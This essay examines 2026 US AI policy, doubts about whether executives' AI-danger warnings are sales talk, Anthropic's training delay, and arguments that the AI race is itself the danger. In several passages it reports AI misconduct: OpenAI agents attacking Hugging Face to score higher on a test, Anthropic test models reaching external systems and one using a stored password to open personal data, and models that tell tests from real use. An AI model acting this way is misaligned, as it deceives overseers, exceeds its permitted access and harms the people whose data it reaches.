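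Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), an essay sceptical of both danger talk and race talk, presents the episode as a collision between the two. The episode fits the pattern oddly, because officials worried about a dangerous American model used a law meant to keep technology from foreigners, and Americans lost access as well.

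States have done more. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, a law on safety plans and incident reports, within days of Trump's December order against state laws. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a law that requires audits. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* describes the claim that a patchwork of rules would help China as the core message of the Republican campaign in Congress, so lawmakers in both states had heard it. State legislators may find the claim easier to ignore than senators do, because nobody expects a single state to compete with China.

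The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a weaker counter-example. Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump signed it the same month he called efforts to slow AI a conspiracy. He was evidently willing to acknowledge the danger as long as no rule slowed American companies.

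Washington and Beijing seem to accept that some accidents could hurt them both. The incident channel they announced that September is meant for warning each other of accidents, which a government that cared only about winning would have little reason to do. The channel does not limit what either side builds, and neither government has given up the competition.

In Congress, arguments about danger and arguments about competition now support different bills. The table shows four bills that lawmakers were discussing after the midterms, as described by Crowell & Moring and by Lau and colleagues.

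| Bill | What it would do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them | Competition |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophes | Danger |
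| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Danger |

The bills about AI's dangers have some Republican support. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in June, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. More than two dozen House members have also joined a new caucus that aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore rates measures that both parties like, such as children's online safety and chip export controls, as most likely to pass.

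Restricting China is still easier than restricting American developers, even after an election in which voters said AI mattered to them. Democrats have made the most progress on the question of when federal law should override state laws. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require audits and disclosures from companies that use AI to build its successors. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

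## Is the talk of danger a sales pitch?

Some of the executives who compete to build the most capable AI are also asking Congress to limit it, which makes many people suspect that their warnings are marketing. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge but thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Critics mean several things by this charge, and evidence against one version may not count against the others.

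### How danger could pay

Warning that a product might end civilisation can also promote it, by implying that it can do a great deal else. Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay, which mentions a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, as partly a "positioning statement". Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats an industry's own claims about its products. On this view, someone who warns that AI will soon outwit humanity accepts what AI companies want customers to believe about its abilities.

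The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful and so encourages people to adopt them. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey dates from early 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a system that makes silly mistakes can still do serious damage. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports safety researchers' objection that calling their warnings "criti-hype" is an insult rather than an argument. They have a point, since a warning can be true even if it also helps to sell AI.

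Danger can also attract money. AI Now calls AGI the "argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything seems to justify any cost. The clearest funding pitch came in 2017, when Altman spoke to American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". But he reportedly appealed to fear of a rival, so the episode is better evidence about race talk than about warnings of extinction. AI Now describes an earlier example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, partly out of anxiety about Japan, spent a billion dollars on a computing programme that failed to meet its own goals.

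Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, points out that Anthropic's warnings have often come shortly before or after a product launch or a financing event. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, and three days later Clark co-wrote an essay about AI that builds itself. Amodei's first call for a slowdown came ten days before a new model, and his second came 11 days after the listing. The blogger admits that he can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is weak evidence, because if a company has a launch or a financing event every three weeks, every warning will fall within 11 days of one.

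A third suspicion is that companies want rules that favour them. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), the Beijing researcher Zhang Xiaorong says that the leading companies want to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper belongs to a state that would gain if American companies lost their lead, but Sacks makes much the same argument. The charge does not fit Amodei's proposed waiting period well, because the wait would delay the companies with the best models and let the others catch up.

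Finally, companies can use talk of danger to excuse haste. AI Now argues that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability", so that each company can say another will build it anyway. Anthropic's share prospectus gives this suspicion some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company's core plan is to have AI build its own successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

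### Signs that the fear is real

Some of the warnings came before there was a product to sell. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. So neither of them invented the fear to sell ChatGPT or Claude. Still, Altman was also pitching a laboratory to Musk in 2015, and a belief someone already holds can later help them sell a product.

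People without an AI company to promote share the concern. Nick Bostrom and his co-authors modelled a race to disaster in 2013, and Hinton kept warning about AI after he left Google. Their agreement makes it hard to explain the whole idea as marketing, but we can't infer from it why a particular executive repeats the idea.

Jacob Coxon's resignation is more direct evidence about people inside the companies. Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right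 about the belief. Hubinger estimated the risk at above 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon gave up his job ten weeks before Anthropic's listing and attacked his employer, which would be an odd way to promote it. How much money he lost depends on what shares he already held. Hubinger still worked there, so he gave up less by replying, but few companies would want a senior scientist to announce that they have no plan for their most important problem.

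Coxon also claimed that many executives tone down their fears for the press. If the warnings were mainly a sales pitch, we would expect executives to be calmer in private and most alarming when they had shares to sell. Anthropic's prospectus partly supports his claim. Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company, though he may be hard to satisfy because he thinks the danger is very great. Anthropic gave 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies routinely list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

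Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". They may well believe this, but it also gives investors a reason to buy the shares.

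A leaked draft bill is evidence on the other side. Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing it to people in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden some state laws. Six weeks later Amodei publicly proposed letting regulators block models much earlier and leaving states free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, but the company had asked for less when it expected only lawmakers and their staff to read the request.

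Amodei answers such doubts by pointing to choices that lost Anthropic money or time. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said that holding back the first Claude for about six months had "real commercial consequences". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a longer list that Amodei gave in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. It includes strict filters on biology questions, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and the delayed release of Mythos. Calvin's own list had included $500 billion of computing deals, the weakened safety policy and a remark by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of those choices.

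### The six-week delay

Anthropic's postponement of its next model is a useful test because the company seems to have described the same decision to two audiences. It filed its prospectus on 26 October, listed its shares on 19 November and published Amodei's essay on 30 November. The table draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Tech Trenches and the Associated Press.

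| | Prospectus | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | "More than a month" | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Purpose | To protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft | To improve security and alignment |
| How Anthropic presented it | As a risk to investors | As a voluntary step towards the law Amodei wants |
| Expected cost | Later revenue and ground lost to competitors | A "substantial" loss of time in a close race |

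Anthropic postponed the start of a training run, though some reports, including Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), described this as a pause in training. A postponed start is much harder for outsiders to notice than an interruption.

The two descriptions are compatible. "More than a month" can mean six weeks, and a delay can be both a risk to shareholders and a safety measure. The law requires companies to tell investors about such risks and penalises false statements in a prospectus, which is why even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical, believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic disclosed the cost before it sold the shares, which a company that wanted only to flatter investors would have preferred not to do.

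The change of purpose matters more. Alignment appears in the essay but not in the reason for the delay reported from the prospectus, perhaps because Anthropic added alignment work after October. Preventing theft is good for safety, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. A company that cared nothing about extinction might have accepted the same delay, so the delay is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

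The jump in the share price on the day of the essay also does not show that the delay was harmless to Anthropic, because investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported it again on the day of the listing. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that follow the indexes had to buy the shares. Investors seem to have been less critical of Anthropic than the AI safety community was. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the company was also facing mounting criticism from that community, once its closest ally.

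Critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. A week after Amodei first called for a slowdown, sources told Reuters that the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum (The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came out three days later, and two more models followed ten days before the listing. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic had told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive (The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). These releases weaken the impression that the company was slowing down. But a delay in pretraining couldn't have affected them, because its effect would come later, when the postponed model would otherwise have been ready.

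### What outsiders could check

Nobody outside Anthropic has published evidence of the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to begin. An auditor could check the date against internal training plans and computing reservations made before the decision to delay. For future delays, Anthropic could give an outside evaluator its schedule and the conditions for starting in advance.

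The auditor would also need to know what the company did with the time and the chips. In Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic says it is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, dozens of whom have already moved, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Personnel records could confirm the transfers, and an auditor could examine a sample of the problems to see how serious they were. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. If Anthropic used the idle chips to improve its existing models, it lost less than six weeks of progress.

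Anthropic has said that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety. Publishing this figure regularly would be especially useful, because readers could compare the months before, during and after the delay and see whether the company's priorities had changed.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt, so what the promise restricts depends on how the company separates safety work from that research. Computer logs could show which projects used the new model, and an evaluator could judge whether those projects were really about safety.

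Anthropic already has outside evaluators who could do some of this. METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, so they were there when it filed the prospectus. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If evaluators can see the records but can't publish them, the public has to trust the evaluators as well as the company.

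### Motive and truth

A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true, so even a perfect audit of the delay would not show whether AI is dangerous. Altman had an obvious motive for his 2017 claim about China, but the better reason to doubt it is that researchers looking in 2025 still found no sign of a Chinese project on that scale. Coxon had much less to gain, but his sincerity doesn't make his forecast accurate. The tests described in the prospectus are evidence of danger, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by reporting them. Four Anthropic models reached external computer systems, and one of them used a stored password to gain administrator access and then opened someone's personal data.

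Motive matters most when outsiders have little to go on except the speaker's word, as with the original date of the delay, and much less when they can examine the evidence themselves.

A warning can be both honest and profitable. Investors can fund people who think AI is dangerous and should be built carefully, but people who think it shouldn't be built have no company to invest in. The executives who warn about AI will therefore tend to be people whose beliefs suit their business, even if all of them are sincere. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but he objects that by building AI anyway, they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

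## The opposing story, in which the race is the danger

Many people who share the executives' fear of AI draw the opposite conclusion. In their story, competition creates much of the danger, because developers who are afraid of losing take fewer precautions. And if nobody can control the resulting AI, everyone may lose, no matter who builds it first.

### Talking, racing and winning

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave an early academic version of this story in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They wrote it in November 2017, less than three months after Putin told schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world. They saw separate dangers in talking about a race, in racing and in winning.

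Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because an official who believes in the race may treat ethical objections as obstacles and foreign researchers as opponents. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, argues that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington security think tank CNAS, tells governments that believing in a race is more dangerous than falling behind, because the belief could lead all of them to rush.

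An actual race tempts competitors to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats competition as a source of catastrophe alongside the dangers of the technology itself. Rivals that feel they must deploy AI quickly to survive are in something like a prisoner's dilemma.

Winning the race could itself be dangerous, because one party might then hold power over everyone else. In *AGI*, a set of slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh included "What if race is won?" among his concerns. He noted that today's AI competitions have many leaders, who keep changing, but that a race to AGI might allow only one winner. This concern is the clearest break with the danger-and-race story, in which victory by the right party is the solution.

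Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for other ways to talk about AI that would encourage cooperation. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared a best-paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics, but seven years later an American commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### Pausing, stopping and pacing

Campaigners who tell this story have made several different demands. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that Musk signed. The signers described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and warned of "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace people. They wanted all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused,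 and no government imposed a moratorium.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, calls the contest a "suicide race". In an October 2024 reply to Amodei's entente strategy, he explained that everyone loses such a race as soon as anyone reaches the finish, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark would let companies keep building AI tools for particular purposes, such as medicine, but not AGI they can't show to be controllable. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest, because neither government wants an uncontrollable machine on its own territory. His plan therefore requires little trust at first, but both governments would have to believe him about the danger.

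Yudkowsky goes further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He and Nate Soares argue that developers cannot choose the goals a trained AI ends up with, so a superintelligence made by anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want a treaty to halt the work worldwide. It would put even small collections of advanced chips under international monitoring, and its members would have to be willing to use force to destroy an illegal data centre.

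Their argument works only if it is nearly certain that control would fail. If control would fail only sometimes, the builder's care still matters. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence with a narrower demand. Its signers, who ranged from Hinton to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". They did not ask companies to stop building less capable AI.

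Protesters have also gone to the companies' offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop. Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London, but he asked DeepMind only to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. A company would give up little by making that promise, because it would not have to act until its rivals agreed, and several such promises could add up to a pause.

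Employees of AI companies made the mildest request. On 28 July 2026 they published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,171 signatures in one early copy. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* also names Amodei. The signers wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

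One signer, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, wrote that by default it is in the interest of individual companies and countries "to push the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off otherwise. The Indian Express quotes his comment in *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

The employees asked for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that they had. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this distinction helped so many people to sign, since they did not have to agree that it was time to slow down, or agree on exactly what they feared.

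| Call | Demand | Who would have to act | When the restraint would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories, or governments if they refused | After at least six months |
| Tegmark, 2024 | Build AI tools but not uncontrollable AGI | The United States and China, then other countries | When developers can show that they can control AGI |
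| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Stop work towards superintelligence everywhere | Governments, by treaty and if necessary by force | No fixed date |
| Trazzi, Sept. 2025 | Promise to stop releasing frontier models if rivals do | Google DeepMind, then its rivals | Not specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence, Oct. 2025 | Ban the development of superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists and the public broadly support going ahead |
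| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop the means to slow down | The US government, with other countries | No restraint yet |

The people closest to the laboratories ask for the least, perhaps because they know better what is practical, or perhaps because they don't want to give up their work.

### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that a race would be bad for the United States in particular. They warned that the country could be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it builds.

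At most one country can win a race, and it might not be the United States. By itself this is a weak argument against racing, because a country that stays out can be overtaken too. The argument works only if American haste draws China into a race it would not otherwise have joined, as Rendall and colleagues fear.

A race could lead to war in several ways. As armed forces automate, leaders have less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that is losing ground might even let a machine decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, both sides might expect to win a war. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had broken into its computers.

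Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would deliberately attack a rival's AI projects. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

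Sarah Kreps argues for speed on similar grounds in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House. She thinks much of the danger comes from a long period before AGI when nobody knows what the technology can do, so governments are more likely to miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, a government is most likely to attack once it can see that a rival is about to win, so greater clarity could lead to the war that Kreps hopes to avoid.

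Loss of control is the danger that earlier arms races lacked. Developers train an AI by rewarding its behavior, but they learn little about the reasons for that behavior, so a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently afterwards. Frontier models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. A race leaves less time to solve this problem, diverts people and money from it, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on it together.

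A race also gives the least careful developer too much influence. If several groups decide separately whether a system is safe enough to build, the most optimistic group builds it, and that group is most likely to have underestimated the danger. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse". Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford a frontier model today, so for now far fewer groups matter.

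Rendall and colleagues rest their advice to Washington on the observation that no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They want the United States to do safety research even if China won't cooperate, and to share what it learns. During the Cold War, American officials told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If one country worked out how to control AI and published the method, others would probably adopt it. They also favour bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

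This advice has the advantage that nobody has to verify anything. But methods for making AI obey people can also make it more useful, as OpenAI found when it trained ChatGPT, so sharing them might speed up the race.

Rendall and colleagues share many of the campaigners' fears but are doubtful about a worldwide moratorium. They think states might not accept the monitoring it would require. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and inspecting large data centres would then no longer be enough.

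### Objections to the opposing story

People who condemn the race may help to create it, because when they warn of a suicide race between America and China, they also tell the public that the two countries are racing. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that it may be hazardous for public figures even to describe AI as a winner-take-all contest. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* covers essays in which British experts warned that the idea of an arms race can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

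A Lowy Institute article describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but fear each other more. Everyone would share the risk of extinction, but only the winner would gain supremacy, so the author concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk". The author means this as a warning, but an official could easily read it as advice.

The conclusion also doesn't follow, because a country that is wiped out loses everything whether or not its rivals die too. Ignoring the risk makes sense only for a government that thinks it can't affect the risk, or that considers defeat nearly as bad as extinction. Tegmark's version avoids this problem because nobody gains supremacy in his suicide race.

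Critics can also oppose a race without claiming that one is under way. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet seem to be racing, and the employees wrote of competitive pressure without naming a rival. The objection is weak against people who criticise the race between companies, because that race certainly exists.

Another objection is that nobody could check whether a rival was obeying a ban or pause. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replies that people hold back from many technologies without elaborate inspections. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and might become more competitive by doing it. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace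 also notes that hardly anyone eats sand, because nobody would benefit, and thinks that building an AI likely to destroy its maker would be just as useless.

Grace's examples show that people can refuse a valuable technology. But companies earn a great deal from each improvement in AI, and they may disagree about when the next one becomes deadly. Her list also includes biological weapons, though she wonders whether these are simply not useful. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them but secretly kept a huge programme, so a widely shared norm can restrain most countries without restraining a powerful one.

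Campaigners may also slow only the developers who listen to them. Grace attributes this objection to Scott Alexander, who argues that safety campaigners have most influence in the United States, mainly over companies that already worry about safety, so reckless companies would win the race. The strength of the objection depends on what campaigners demand. Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did, so if it had agreed, OpenAI and Google could have carried on. Trazzi's conditional promise avoids that problem. A law would slow careless American companies along with careful ones, but not Chinese companies. Grace also points out that people tend to treat a temporary slowdown as if it would gain no time.

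Rinehart's *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) disputes the idea that competition makes developers careless, arguing that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for everyday behaviour, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. But customers have less reason to pay for protection against dangers they never see, such as a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Competition had not solved that problem by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to score higher on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

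People who fear tyranny more than losing control of AI may think the opposing story understates the danger of a rival winning. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the rival could not control a superintelligence either. Rendall and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to fear lasting totalitarian rule, but answer that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator. Neither reply helps much if a hostile government builds a superintelligence that obeys it. To prevent that, critics of racing need the rival to hold back or somebody to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to see force used against a country that refuses to hold back,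 which could start the kind of war Rendall and colleagues want to avoid.

### What executives and governments now say

In 2024 the companies seemed to be moving away from the opposing story. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* observed that they had stopped warning about more capable AI and now warned about China getting it first. By the summer of 2026, some executives had partly returned to the opposing story. Metz and Ghaffary report that in June Anthropic argued that governments and developers should be able to "slow or temporarily pause" dangerous work. On the day the employees' letter came out, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Gold reports that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work on the subject, and Amodei made pacing his main public cause that September.

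The campaigners can't take all the credit. The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The attack probably affected him more than any letter, though it can't explain Anthropic's June statement, which came before it. The executives have also adopted only the campaigners' mildest demand. Altman and Amodei want to keep building under shared limits, and neither supports the general halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

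Meta's leaders have been less consistent. Its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter and warned in a comment of "unprecedented social and safety risks". The company declined to comment on the letter. Less than two weeks later, Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

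Governments have changed their language less. The employees addressed their request to the US government, and within seven weeks the president was calling efforts to slow AI a conspiracy. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing comes closest to the international effort the employees wanted, but neither government has announced any work on tools for pacing. Some members of Congress have gone further than the employees with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would put much of the 2025 statement's demand into law.
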